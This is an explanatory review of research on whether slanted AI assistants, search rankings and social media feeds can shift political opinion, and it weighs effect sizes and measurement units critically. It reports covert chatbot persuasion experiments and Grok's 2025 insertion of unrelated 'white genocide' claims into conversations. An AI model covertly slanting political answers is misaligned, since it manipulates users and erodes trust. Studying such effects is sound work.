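# Can biased AI assistants shift political opinion at scale? The evidence

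## What a slanted assistant is and how opinion change is measured

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok use large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text, to reply to whatever a user types. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) cites a March 2026 poll in which 39% of Americans said they had used AI to understand politics, if only rarely. A few companies supply most of these assistants, so a political lean in one company's answers can reach millions of people. Researchers have tested whether such a lean changes what people think and how they vote. Their experiments define bias in several ways and report results in different units, and a reader who mistakes one unit for another can greatly overestimate or underestimate an effect.

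### Slant and its sources

An assistant is slanted if its answers consistently favour one political side through their claims, emphasis, omissions or sources.

Latent slant arises from training, without anyone instructing the model to take a side. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had participants read about the 1919 Seattle general strike and student protests in the US in 1968. Some read Wikipedia's account, and others read one that OpenAI's model GPT-4o wrote when asked for a plain summary. Those who read the GPT-4o version then gave slightly more liberal answers to questions about strikes and school curricula than those who read Wikipedia's.

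A user can also request slant, for example when a campaigner asks for a speech against a tax. The campaigner knows which way the speech leans, but its audience may not.

Finally, the provider can set the slant, either in training or through the system prompt, a set of instructions that the company places before every conversation and users normally do not see. In May 2025 Grok, the assistant of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, treat this as a crude example of what a company could do more quietly by favouring some sources or arguments over others. Experimenters imitate provider-set slant with hidden instructions. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can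 Influence Political Decision-Making*, attached a liberal or conservative instruction to each message a participant sent and told participants about it only at the end.

The line between latent and provider-set slant is blurry, because companies choose their training data and can correct a lean or leave it alone. Most say they aim for some form of neutrality. Anthropic aims for "political even-handedness", and OpenAI says ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction. Metaxa and Engler argue that the political output of these systems reflects companies' choices rather than accident. A user who sees only the answers cannot tell whether a slant comes from an instruction or from training.

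Slant is also different from factual error. The summaries in the history experiment were accurate but slanted in their framing and emphasis. When the BBC tested four assistants on its own news stories in 2025, 19% of the answers introduced factual errors, but a wrong date or a garbled quotation need not favour any party. Fixing one problem does not fix the other, and Metaxa and Engler point to research in which training a model for truthfulness produced a left-leaning model.

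Slant also differs from agreeing with the user. An assistant that flatters everyone gives left-wing answers to left-wing users and right-wing answers to right-wing users, so its answers have no consistent lean. It may harden opinions on both sides without changing the average. Memory features, which carry a user's details from one conversation to the next, make slant and flattery harder to tell apart, because an outside tester using an account with no history may see different answers from those a regular user gets.

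Measured slant depends on the point of comparison. Shu and colleagues used Wikipedia. Fisher and colleagues used the same model without a partisan instruction, but on topics that liberals tend to favour, this supposedly neutral version moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction. An experiment that compares a slanted assistant with an unmodified one therefore measures only the effect of the added slant, because any effect of the latent slant occurs in both groups and cancels out.

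### From one conversation to a population

The effect of a slanted assistant on a population depends on how many people receive slanted answers, how much each person's opinion shifts, how much of that shift lasts, and whether people shift in the same direction.

The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that people must receive a message before they can accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) applied this to chatbots in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They pointed out that nearly all earlier experiments had measured only acceptance, because researchers pay participants to read or chat. To see what it costs to get people to receive a chatbot's messages, they bought adverts on Meta's platforms offering people a dollar to talk with one. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advert, 73 (fewer than 1%) wrote at least two messages. A company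 whose assistant people already use doesn't need to attract them this way, but the political topic still has to come up.

Persistence is the share of an immediate effect that remains when researchers ask again later. In the same study, one conversation immediately raised support for letting immigrants without legal status pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points. Five weeks later, the increase was about 5 points, less than half the original effect. On an index that averaged three related questions, the effect fell from 0.363 to 0.206 of a scale point, so more than half remained. Measured persistence therefore depends partly on which measure the researchers treat as the outcome.

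A company that favoured one side would push all its users towards it. Velez and colleagues instead had their chatbot argue against whatever each user already believed about universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, and counted movement towards the argued side as positive. The score therefore rose both when supporters became less supportive and when opponents became less opposed, although these shifts would have offset each other in a referendum. Shifts among users of two rival assistants with opposite leans would also offset each other.

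An invented example shows how fast the total shrinks. Suppose a town has 10,000 voters, and 2,000 of them get slanted answers about a local tax. If 5% of those 2,000 come to support the tax, that is 100 people. If two-fifths of the change lasts until polling day, 40 remain. If a rival assistant has moved 30 others the opposite way, the net gain is 10 voters, or 0.1% of the town. Real cases are messier because these numbers depend on each other. Velez and colleagues note that the people who bring up politics with a chatbot are probably those who follow it most closely, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

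### Reading the numbers

Most experiments record opinions on a scale, often with five steps or running from 0 to 100, and report the change in the average answer, whereas an election counts votes. Suppose 100 voters rate a candidate from 0 to 100 and vote for her if their rating is above 50. Forty-five rate her at 20, forty-five at 80 and ten at 40. If every rating rises by 3 points, the average rises by 3 but she gains no votes. If the ten had started at 49 instead of 40, the same rise would have put them all above 50 and increased her share from 45% to 55%. The number of votes changed by a 3-point shift therefore depends on how many people are close to the threshold, and it need not be 3% of voters.

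Velez and colleagues reported opinion change both as movement on a scale and as a shift in yes-or-no answers. Eight weeks of covert persuasion, in which the chatbot slipped its arguments into ordinary conversations, moved opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. One session of overt persuasion, an open argument about the policy, moved it by 0.49 points. A scale from 1 to 5 has four steps, so these shifts equal a little over 1 point and about 12 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers treated one of their three questions as a yes-or-no ballot, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, so the overt shift was nearly twice as large as it was on the 100-point scale.

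Part of this comes from how researchers sort answers. Chen and colleagues, like Velez and colleagues, counted any degree of support as a yes and grouped indifference with opposition. This method counts a shift from "neither agree nor disagree" to mild agreement as a full conversion but does not count a shift from strong opposition to indifference.

Dividing an effect by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely opinions are spread, allows comparison across scales. In the history experiment, a difference of 0.1 on a five-point scale equalled 0.14 SD, which implies an SD of about 0.7 points. In the basic income study, 0.49 points equalled 0.36 SD, which implies an SD of nearly 1.4 points, so a difference of 0.1 points there would have been only about 0.07 SD. Likewise, effects that are equal in SD can be quite different in scale points.

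If a share *p* of voters backs one of two candidates, the standard deviation of the vote is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). In an even race this is 0.5, so one percentage point is 0.02 SD. An effect of 0.36 SD would then be 18 points, not far from the 21 that Velez and colleagues found on their mock ballot.

The intention-to-treat effect compares everyone assigned to the slanted system with everyone assigned to the ordinary one, including people who never saw a slanted answer. In the basic income study it was 0.034 SD. Assignment to the slanted system raised the share of people who had at least one conversation containing the intended argument by 51 percentage points. The complier effect is the average effect on people who had such a conversation because of their assignment. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an estimate about twice as large as the intention-to-treat effect, which the researchers put at 0.068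 SD before rounding. This estimate assumes that assignment changed opinions only through such conversations and made nobody less likely to have one.

The intention-to-treat effect measures the average change in opinion across all users when a company slants its assistant, including those the slant never reaches. The complier effect measures the change among those it does reach. Because the intention-to-treat effect already accounts for people who were never reached, multiplying it by a guess about exposure discounts the effect twice. When a study pays participants to hold the persuasive conversation, the slant reaches nearly everyone, so the two effects are almost equal.

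Search engine experiments often use another unit, vote manipulation power, which is the percentage increase in the number of people who prefer the candidate favoured by the results. If that number rises from 40 to 50 in a group of 100, the vote manipulation power is 25%, although the candidate's vote share has risen by 10 percentage points.

### What adverts and canvassers achieve

Political scientists had measured persuasion for decades before chatbots, and their results provide a basis for comparison. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small*, tested 49 adverts from the 2016 US presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks, they showed some participants campaign adverts and others a car insurance advert, then asked for opinions and voting intentions. On average, an advert moved a candidate's favourability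 by 0.049 points on a five-point scale. It moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero in this study. Effects were similarly small across adverts, whether attack or promotional, and across Democrats, Republicans and independents.

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 field experiments on mail, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertising in real campaigns, and added nine of their own on canvassing. The table gives their pooled estimates from the existing studies, in percentage points of vote share, with the 95% confidence interval (the range of plausible values given the data).

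| Setting | Estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary elections | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

An effect of 0.13 points is about one voter in 800. Kalla and Broockman attribute the pattern to party labels and competing information. Late in a general election, most voters know which party a candidate belongs to and have heard the arguments they care to remember, so one more message adds little. Primaries and ballot measures lack the party label, so messages can have a larger effect there. Opposing campaigns canceling each other out can't explain the small effects in these experiments, because a rival campaign doesn't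 know which voters the researchers assigned to receive the message and so can't respond to those voters alone.

Mail, television and doorstep conversation have mostly failed to shift general elections by several points. It is more reasonable to expect a new medium to have an effect that large in a referendum, in a primary or on an unfamiliar issue. An effect measured minutes after the message and months before the election is weak evidence of an effect on polling day.

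This benchmark is limited because both sets of studies measure the effect of one more message on top of all the others, not the effect of a whole campaign, let alone years of daily use of a single assistant. Coppock and colleagues point out that small effects could add up over many adverts, and that even a small one could decide a close race.

Chatbots have also outperformed adverts in experiments. In the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, conversations with two Claude models were about as persuasive as video appeals from people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) repeated the comparison with four newer models. On the college tuition question, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a video of 30 to 60 seconds.

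The video's 13.5-point effect matters as much as the 20.3-point effect. Short political videos produce double-digit shifts when researchers require people to watch and ask about a policy straight afterwards, while campaign contact late in a general election changes almost no votes. Some of the gap arises because opinions on a policy change more easily than the choice of a candidate, and some comes from differences in attention and delay. In 2025, Chen and colleagues asked twelve academics and campaign practitioners how much of a survey effect would remain in unskippable YouTube adverts. The median answer was 14%, with a range from 1% to 60%. Applied to a 13-point effect, the median gives 1.8 points and the range runs from 0.13 to nearly 8. The remaining share could be larger or smaller for an assistant that people open by choice and have come to trust, and only experiments in everyday use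 can narrow the estimate.

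## Experiments with biased search rankings and single-answer devices

Concern that a technology company could tilt elections by slanting information began with search engines, before chatbots. The order of search results affects which pages people open, and Google handles about 90% of searches in most countries. Robert Epstein, a psychologist at the American Institute for Behavioral Research and Technology, a non-profit in California, argues that this gives one company the power to decide close elections. In *America's Digital Shield*, Epstein (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee that Google had shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016 and that, without outside monitoring, it could shift between 6.4 and 25.5 million in 2024. These claims rest on more than ten years of experiments, first with ranked search results and later with devices that give a single answer, as today's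 assistants do.

### Five experiments on ranking order

Epstein and Robertson published the first five experiments in 2015 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and named their finding the search engine manipulation effect. Participants read short, neutral biographies of the candidates, rated each one for trust, likeability and overall impression, and said whom they would vote for that day. They had up to 15 minutes to research the candidates on Kadoodle, a mock search engine that looked and worked much like Google. It listed 30 real search results over five pages, and each result opened a copy of a real web page. Afterwards, participants answered the same questions.

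All participants could open the same 30 web pages, and only the order of the pages varied. In the experiments with two candidates, independent raters had scored how strongly each page favoured one candidate over the other. One group saw the pages most favourable to the first candidate at the top and those most favourable to the opponent at the bottom. A second group saw the reverse order, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither.

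The first three experiments took place in San Diego and used the 2010 Australian contest between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott. Epstein and Robertson picked a foreign election so that participants would have no settled preference, and average familiarity with the candidates was 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 10. In the second and third experiments, they disguised the slant by placing one opposing page among the top results. The fourth experiment repeated the third online with Americans from all 50 states. For the fifth, they recruited undecided voters in India during the 2014 general election who had not yet voted. Each voter saw results slanted towards Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi, and there was no control group.

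The table shows the vote manipulation power (VMP) that Epstein and Robertson reported, alongside the average gain in vote share calculated from their published vote counts.

| Experiment | Participants | VMP | Gain in vote share | Showed no awareness of slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no disguise | 102 | 48.4% | 22 points | 75% |
| San Diego, light disguise | 102 | 63.3% | 28 points | 85% |
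| San Diego, stronger disguise | 102 | 36.7% | 16 points | 100% |
| US, online | 2,100 | 37.1% | 19 points | 91.4% |
| India, during the election | 2,150 | 10.6% | 3.6 points | 99.5% |

Epstein and Robertson concluded that biased rankings can shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, and by up to 80% in some groups, usually without the voters noticing.

### What vote manipulation power measures

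Suppose 100 undecided voters split evenly between two candidates. A VMP of 40% means that the favoured candidate's support grows by 40%, from 50 voters to 70, while her opponent's falls to 30. The 20 voters who switched raise her vote share by 20 percentage points and give her a 40-point lead.

The same VMP represents fewer votes for a candidate who starts with less support. If a candidate starts with 20 votes out of 100, a VMP of 40% is only eight more votes. If she starts with 80, her VMP can't exceed 25%, because only 20 voters are left to win over.

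Epstein and Robertson loosely describe vote manipulation power (VMP) as the proportion of undecided voters whom a ranking can sway. In *Watching the watchers*, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig pointed out that the measure adds together the gains of groups pushed in opposite directions, while a real manipulator would push everyone the same way. In an evenly split two-way race, the result is twice the average gain in vote share. Zweig used invented numbers to show that with three candidates the sum can exceed 100%.

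Zweig also rejected the formula that converts VMP into an election margin, but here Epstein and Robertson's arithmetic holds. They write the largest lead that a search company could overturn in a two-person race as

*W* = *i* × *u* × VMP,

where *i* is the share of voters with internet access and *u* is the share of those who are undecided. Each voter who switches adds one vote to one side and removes one from the other, so 20 switchers in 100 change the margin by 40. VMP is therefore the right number for the margin, provided that the undecided voters start evenly split. If 80% of voters are online, 10% of those are undecided and VMP is 25%, the formula gives 2 percentage points.

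Zweig also objected to the control group in the online US experiment, where support for Gillard rose by about 6 points although the search order favoured neither candidate. Gillard gained 25 points in the group whose rankings favoured her, while Abbott gained only 13 in his. Zweig took such differences as a sign that the effect depends heavily on the candidate. But correcting for the general drift towards Gillard gives gains of about 18 and 19 points, so ranking order had a real and nearly symmetrical effect in this experiment.

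The India result is much weaker than the headline suggests. Support rose by about 4 points for Gandhi, 2 for Kejriwal and 4 for Modi, so Zweig puts the effect at 2 to 4% of voters. Epstein and Robertson raised the VMP from 10.6% to 19.8% by leaving out 56 people who had moved away from the favoured candidate, while still counting the 133 who had moved towards the favoured candidate. Counting both groups gives a net gain of 77 people.

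Epstein and Robertson justified this by arguing that a search company could identify contrary voters and spare them the slanted results. But they identified these voters only by how they had reacted, and this method would produce an apparent effect even where none existed. If a candidate with 700 supporters loses 50 and gains 50 others, total support has not changed. Excluding the 50 who left makes support appear to have grown from 650 to 700, or by nearly 8%.

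The 80% figure has a similar weakness. It comes from moderate Republicans in the online US experiment, who were one of many overlapping groups that Epstein and Robertson examined. Zweig compares this to throwing dice until an unusual run appears, because researchers who examine enough small groups will find a very large effect by chance.

### Replications, warnings and other topics

Epstein's group has found the effect again in further experiments. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) reports three experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries, using the 2015 British election between David Cameron and Ed Miliband. When participants were shown no warning, the slanted order produced a VMP of 39.0%, almost the same as the 37.1% in the earlier online experiment.

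They then tested whether warnings reduced the effect. When a banner above the results named the candidate whom the ranking favoured, VMP fell to 22.1%. When a label beside each result also showed whom it favoured, VMP fell to 13.8%. People who saw warnings clicked more often on results further down and spent more time reading them. About a third of the effect remained even with the most detailed warning, and only alternating the results between the candidates removed it.

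These results complicate Epstein's claim that people who notice the slant are influenced more. In the online experiment with the Australian candidates, VMP was 45.0% among the 120 people who noticed and 36.3% among the rest, but the margins of error overlapped. The gap was larger in later experiments. People who noticed the slant may simply have read more of the slanted pages, in which case noticing it did not cause the larger shift. The 2017 experiments are better evidence on awareness because they randomly assigned who received a warning, and the warnings weakened the effect.

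Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, tested opinions on issues rather than candidates. They asked 1,137 US residents whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, whether fracking is helpful or dangerous, and whether people are born gay or choose to be. Only people who said they had no strong beliefs on the topic could take part. The number who chose the view favoured by the search results rose by 25.0% for artificial intelligence, 30.9% for fracking and 17.8% for homosexuality. The rise for artificial intelligence was from 124 to 155 people out of 246, or nearly 13 percentage points.

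Biased search rankings can therefore shift weakly held opinions on policy as well as preferences between people the participants don't know. However, the results are weak evidence about current opinion on these topics, because Epstein and Li recruited participants for the artificial intelligence and fracking experiments in March 2016. Views on artificial intelligence in particular may have hardened in the ten years since.

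### One answer instead of a list

Search engine users can scroll past the first result, but a voice assistant such as Amazon's Alexa usually gives only one reply. Google also often places a box with a direct answer above its results. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested both formats in three experiments with 1,736 Americans.

The first experiment combined an answer box with search results biased in the same direction. VMP was 48.7% with the box and 44.1% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. With the box, people opened an average of 3.35 results, down from 4.25. In the second experiment, the results were balanced and only the box was biased. VMP was 38.6%.

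One version of the box began with "Julia Gillard is the better candidate", and the other declared Abbott the better choice. Participants' votes moved towards the recommended candidate, but their ratings of the candidates' trustworthiness and likeability did not move significantly more for one than for the other. Epstein and colleagues attribute this to how little the box told people about either politician. People choosing between two unfamiliar candidates may have used the recommendation to settle a near tie, or may have guessed what the experimenters wanted. Voters with other reasons to prefer one candidate have less need of a recommendation.

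For the third experiment, the researchers built a simulated Alexa and used the 2019 Australian election between Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten. Participants picked questions from a list of ten and heard spoken answers. VMP was 43.8% after one answer, 59.5% after four and 65.8% after six. When the second of six answers favoured the other candidate, VMP was 50.0%, and far fewer people reported bias.

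The two slanted groups heard nearly identical answers with the candidates' names swapped. In one group, Morrison wanted a stronger relationship with the United States while Shorten wanted more trade with Russia and China. In the other, the positions were reversed, so at least one group heard a misleading description of the candidates. American participants who knew nothing else about either man had good reason to prefer the one who sounded friendlier to their country. The experiment shows that people act on relevant claims when they have no others, but it does not show that a talking device adds persuasive power, because no group read the same claims in a leaflet or newspaper.

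People also treated spoken answers differently from search rankings. Among those who heard four answers favoring the same side, VMP was 21.7% for people who reported bias and 75.0% for people who did not. After six answers, this difference nearly disappeared, even though two in five participants now reported bias. The researchers suggest that people trust the top of a search page because the correct answer to a simple factual question usually appears there, and that voice assistants lack this advantage.

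Epstein and Flores (2024), in *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)*, adapted the same design to video by changing the order of videos on a simulated YouTube, and reported VMPs of more than 50%.

### Repeated exposure

Most of these experiments exposed people to slanted content in one short session, but a real search engine could do so for months. In *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025) therefore had people search three times, each time with results slanted towards the same candidate. They recruited undecided American voters in May 2016 and used Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton as the candidates. Participants rated their familiarity with each candidate at about 8 out of 10.

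VMP was 14.3% after the first search, 20.2% after the second and 22.6% after the third. If the group began evenly split, these are gains of about 7, 10 and 11 points of vote share. A separate group that searched only once had a VMP of 11.5%, or nearly 6 points.

Two further experiments again used the little-known Australian candidates. On a simulated Twitter, VMP rose from 49.7% to 69.1% over three rounds. On the simulated Alexa, it rose from 72.1% to 98.6%. If voters were evenly split at the start, a VMP of 98.6% would leave almost all of them supporting the favoured candidate.

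Epstein and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments may have underestimated the effect, because real users could meet similar content dozens or hundreds of times. Repetition did increase the effect, but the gains shrank. In the experiment with Trump and Clinton, the second search added 5.9 percentage points to vote manipulation power (VMP) and the third added only 2.4. Participants also did all three searches in a single experiment, answering the same voting questions four times. That pattern can't be confidently extended to months of ordinary use, and the researchers say they don't know what effect additional exposures would have.

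### From a mock election to a real one

Familiarity with the candidates makes the largest visible difference. In the online US experiment with Gillard and Abbott, VMP was 38.7% among people who knew little about the candidates and 19.3% among those who said they knew them well. VMP was 10.6% in India, where average familiarity ranged from 7.7 to 8.5 out of 10, and between 11.5% and 14.3% after one search about Trump and Clinton. One search session has moved vote share among undecided people by roughly 4 to 7 points when they knew the candidates, compared with 16 to 28 points when they did not.

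Epstein and colleagues defend the use of foreign elections. They argue that prior knowledge would otherwise obscure the content's effect, and that many real voters know surprisingly little about candidates or issues. This argument is reasonable for obscure local contests and new ballot questions, where campaign messages also have larger effects, but it is much weaker for a presidential election.

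The experiment in India partly addresses the objection about artificial conditions. Its participants were eligible voters choosing among politicians they knew during a real campaign. They had already heard from parties, newspapers and friends, yet the slanted ranking still shifted some of their preferences. However, the second vote came immediately after the search, so rivals had no chance to respond, and the researchers did not check how participants later voted.

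The experiments in this series have not tested whether the changes in opinion last. Epstein and Robertson acknowledged in 2015 that they could not rule out a temporary effect, since attitude changes produced in a laboratory sometimes last only hours. They argued that a company trying to influence an election would expose people repeatedly, and speculated that the new preferences would then become stable and grow stronger. Ten years later, Epstein and colleagues wrote that their findings gave no insight into how long the changes last.

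Like the paid chatbot studies, these experiments guarantee that people see the biased material, which an election does not. In the Trump and Clinton experiment, the researchers excluded anyone who left without opening a web page. Real users also choose their own search terms, whereas Kadoodle supplied a neutral query containing both candidates' names. Epstein and colleagues concede that this may have increased trust in the results.

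Epstein's argument about competition is stronger. A candidate can answer an opponent's television advert with another advert, but cannot buy a correction inside a ranking that one company controls. The candidate can still reach the same voter through other channels after the search. The experiments do not include that later campaigning, so they cannot show how much of the slant's effect it would undo.

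If 80% of voters are online and 10% of those are undecided, Epstein and Robertson's formula implies that the VMP of 10.6% found in India could overturn a lead of about 0.85 percentage points in a two-person race, and a somewhat smaller one with three candidates. This assumes that every undecided voter online sees the slanted results and that the whole effect lasts until polling day. Under those assumptions, a company could change the winner of an extremely close election. The formula gives shifts of several points across an electorate only if many more voters are undecided or the effect is much larger than it was in India.

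Epstein and colleagues made such a calculation for single-answer devices, assuming that 10% of 150 million American voters were undecided and relied on computers for answers. Applying the answer box's VMP of 39% gave about 2.9 million switched votes. But the 39% came from people choosing between Australian politicians they had barely heard of, minutes after reading in an answer box that one was better. A VMP like India's would reduce the total to about 800,000, and neither estimate allows for the effect fading.

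### Ranking order or one-sided reading

A slanted ranking could shift opinions because people believe that whatever comes first must be best, or because they read only a few pages that all take the same side. Epstein favours the first explanation. He argues that each time the top result correctly answers a simple question, it strengthens searchers' habit of trusting top results, much as rewards train rats in a laboratory box. He reports that in one experiment, placing the answers to simple questions at random positions in the list weakened the influence of later political search results.

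The main experiments cannot separate the two explanations, because changing the order of the results also changed what people read. Participants typically opened about four results, mostly from the first page, and in the slanted groups nearly all of that page favoured one candidate.

Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, tested ranking order independently of Epstein's institute. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. They recruited people with mild opinions on five debated topics and showed them search results that were balanced overall but ranked with one of three degrees of bias. Attitude change did not differ between the three degrees of bias. In an analysis they had not planned, people tended to move towards the majority view among the results they had examined.

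This is evidence against the idea that a high position persuades people by itself. A ranking could still persuade people by steering them to one-sided material, but the support for that explanation is weaker because the analysis was exploratory. Epstein and colleagues list the study among full or partial replications of the search engine manipulation effect, which is generous because ranking bias made no measurable difference in the experiment. Their own multiple exposure experiments were not preregistered.

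If biased rankings shift opinion mainly because users trust the top result, a device that gives one answer would lose much of the effect, since it has no ranked list. But if they shift opinion because users read only one side, a single answer could be at least as influential as a slanted ranking, because the user may read nothing else.

### What Google users see and choose

Whether Google's rankings favour a party is a separate question from whether a ranking could shift votes. Researchers have audited real searches by asking volunteers to install browser extensions that record their results. Robertson, Jiang and colleagues did this with 187 people after Trump's inauguration for *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search* (2018). They scored each website by whether Democrats or Republicans were more likely to share it on Twitter, and found little evidence that Google mainly showed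 people results matching their politics. Sites near the bottom of the page leaned further left than those near the top, so giving more weight to higher results moved the average slightly to the right.

Robertson, who co-wrote the 2015 study with Epstein, later led a larger one, *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to on Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023). It combined surveys with browser records from the 2018 and 2020 US elections. In both years, the news sites participants clicked on or visited matched their partisan identity more closely than the sites in their search results did. Participants also visited more unreliable news than Google had shown them. The researchers concluded that users' own choices, more than Google's algorithm, drove their contact with partisan and unreliable news.

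These findings weaken the claim that search engines trap people in partisan news. They don't prove that Google is neutral, because its rankings could lean the same way for everyone, whatever their politics. A score for a whole website can also miss a slant in an individual article. Epstein and colleagues cite a 2019 audit that found a liberal lean in Google's news boxes, but they acknowledge that there may simply have been more left-leaning stories. An audit of what people see cannot by itself show whether a company intended the result.

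Epstein has responded by collecting more data. By March 2025 his institute was recording what several platforms showed to more than 16,000 registered US voters and had saved over 120 million items. Epstein says these recordings have revealed strong political bias, but he and his colleagues wrote that they could not yet measure exactly how much similarly biased political content voters were seeing. Estimating how many votes were shifted requires that measure and an effect size that holds outside the laboratory.

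Epstein's broadest claim, which appeared in the University of Chicago publication ProMarket, is that Google has probably been determining the outcomes of upwards of 25% of the world's national elections. The figure may come from his 2015 paper with Robertson, which noted that nearly 25% of national elections are won by margins under 3%. That percentage counts elections close enough for a large manipulation to matter, whether or not anyone manipulated them.

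## Experiments and audits of social media feeds

Unlike a search engine, a social media feed ranks posts without the user entering a query. In public debate about feeds, as about search engines, people often merge two questions: whether the algorithm shows more of one political side than a chronological feed would, and whether any such difference changes users' opinions.

### Which side the algorithm amplifies

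Twitter began ranking its home feed by machine learning in 2016, but it left a random 1% of users worldwide on the old feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) compared this control group, which had nearly 2 million daily active accounts, with a sample of users on the ranked feed. Five of the six researchers worked at Twitter and the sixth was a paid consultant there.

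The study measured amplification by comparing the share of users on each feed who saw at least one post from a party. If 10% of users on the chronological feed and 20% of users on the ranked feed saw one, the party's amplification was 100%. If the shares were equal, it was 0%.

The researchers applied this measure to posts from 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries between April and August 2020. In six of the seven, the algorithm amplified the largest mainstream party of the right more than its counterpart on the left. In Canada, amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals, and in the United Kingdom it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. In Germany, the difference could have been due to chance. The pattern held when the researchers left out senior members of government. The algorithm generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less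 than moderate ones.

When Huszár and colleagues scored politicians individually, though, they found no link between party and amplification. Both findings can be true because a party's reach counts each user only once. Suppose two politicians from one party each reach 100 people on the chronological feed and 200 on the ranked feed, an amplification of 100% each. If they share the same audience on both feeds, the party's amplification is also 100%. If they share an audience on the chronological feed but reach separate audiences on the ranked one, the party goes from 100 people to 400, an amplification of 300%. The audit therefore shows that the ranked feed spread right-wing parties' posts to a wider range of people, but not that it amplified a typical right-wing politician more.

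For American news outlets, the lean was slight and depended on whose ratings were used to classify them. Based on ratings from the company AllSides, the algorithm amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and right-leaning outlets slightly more than left-leaning ones. Based on ratings from Ad Fontes Media, the most left-wing outlets gained 10.5%, less than the other groups. The true differences may be larger than measured, because users on the chronological feed still saw posts that others had found through the ranked feed and shared.

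For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recorded the first 100 posts that volunteers would see in X's chronological and algorithmic feeds in 2023, after Elon Musk had bought Twitter and renamed it X. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic feed, while liberal posts made up 32.0% and 33.0%. Both feeds held about twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones, probably because Democrats outnumbered Republicans among the participants by more than two to one. The algorithm made a bigger difference to the kind of account people saw. News organisations produced 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feed but 11.3% in the algorithmic feed, while political activists produced 21.5% and 27.3%.

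A newer audit used AI agents instead of human volunteers. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) reports that political posts made up 38.0% of X's chronological feed and were 14.2% more common in the algorithmic feed, which works out to about 43% of posts there. The algorithm amplified right-leaning posts for every type of user and had no significant effect on left-leaning posts. A feed that only matched people's politics would have shown left-leaning users more left-leaning posts.

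Algorithms also sometimes amplify posts that match a user's politics. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* found that for 51 volunteers on the far left, the algorithm amplified posts from far-left accounts they followed by 21.8% (plausible range 5.0% to 42.6%). Users' own choices about whom to follow matter more than either effect. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025), an audit of Twitter around the 2022 US midterm elections, found that the algorithm changed the partisan balance of the feed, but only slightly compared with the differences between people who followed different networks of accounts.

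Ranking also favours angry posts. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological baseline. The ranked posts were 0.24 SD more partisan and expressed 0.24 SD more hostility towards the other side. Among political posts, the ranked ones expressed 0.75 SD more anger. An article on the French news site 24matins, *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* (2026), reports similar results from a study of 715 American users of X, in which replies helped spread posts that angered people.

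This preference for engagement could produce a political lean that nobody chose, the feed equivalent of latent slant in an assistant. Posts in X's algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the algorithm promotes highly engaging political posts, which in the United States in 2023 happened to be more conservative. In another country or year, the same ranking rule could favour the left. The right's advantage on Twitter in 2020, two years before Musk bought it, supports this explanation. But as with Google's results, an audit can't show what the company intended.

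### Switching the algorithm off on Facebook and Instagram

The largest experiments on opinion took place on Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, during the 2020 US presidential election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a random group of consenting users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). About 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram took part, according to an announcement from the lead researcher's university (Princeton SPIA, *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election*, 2023).

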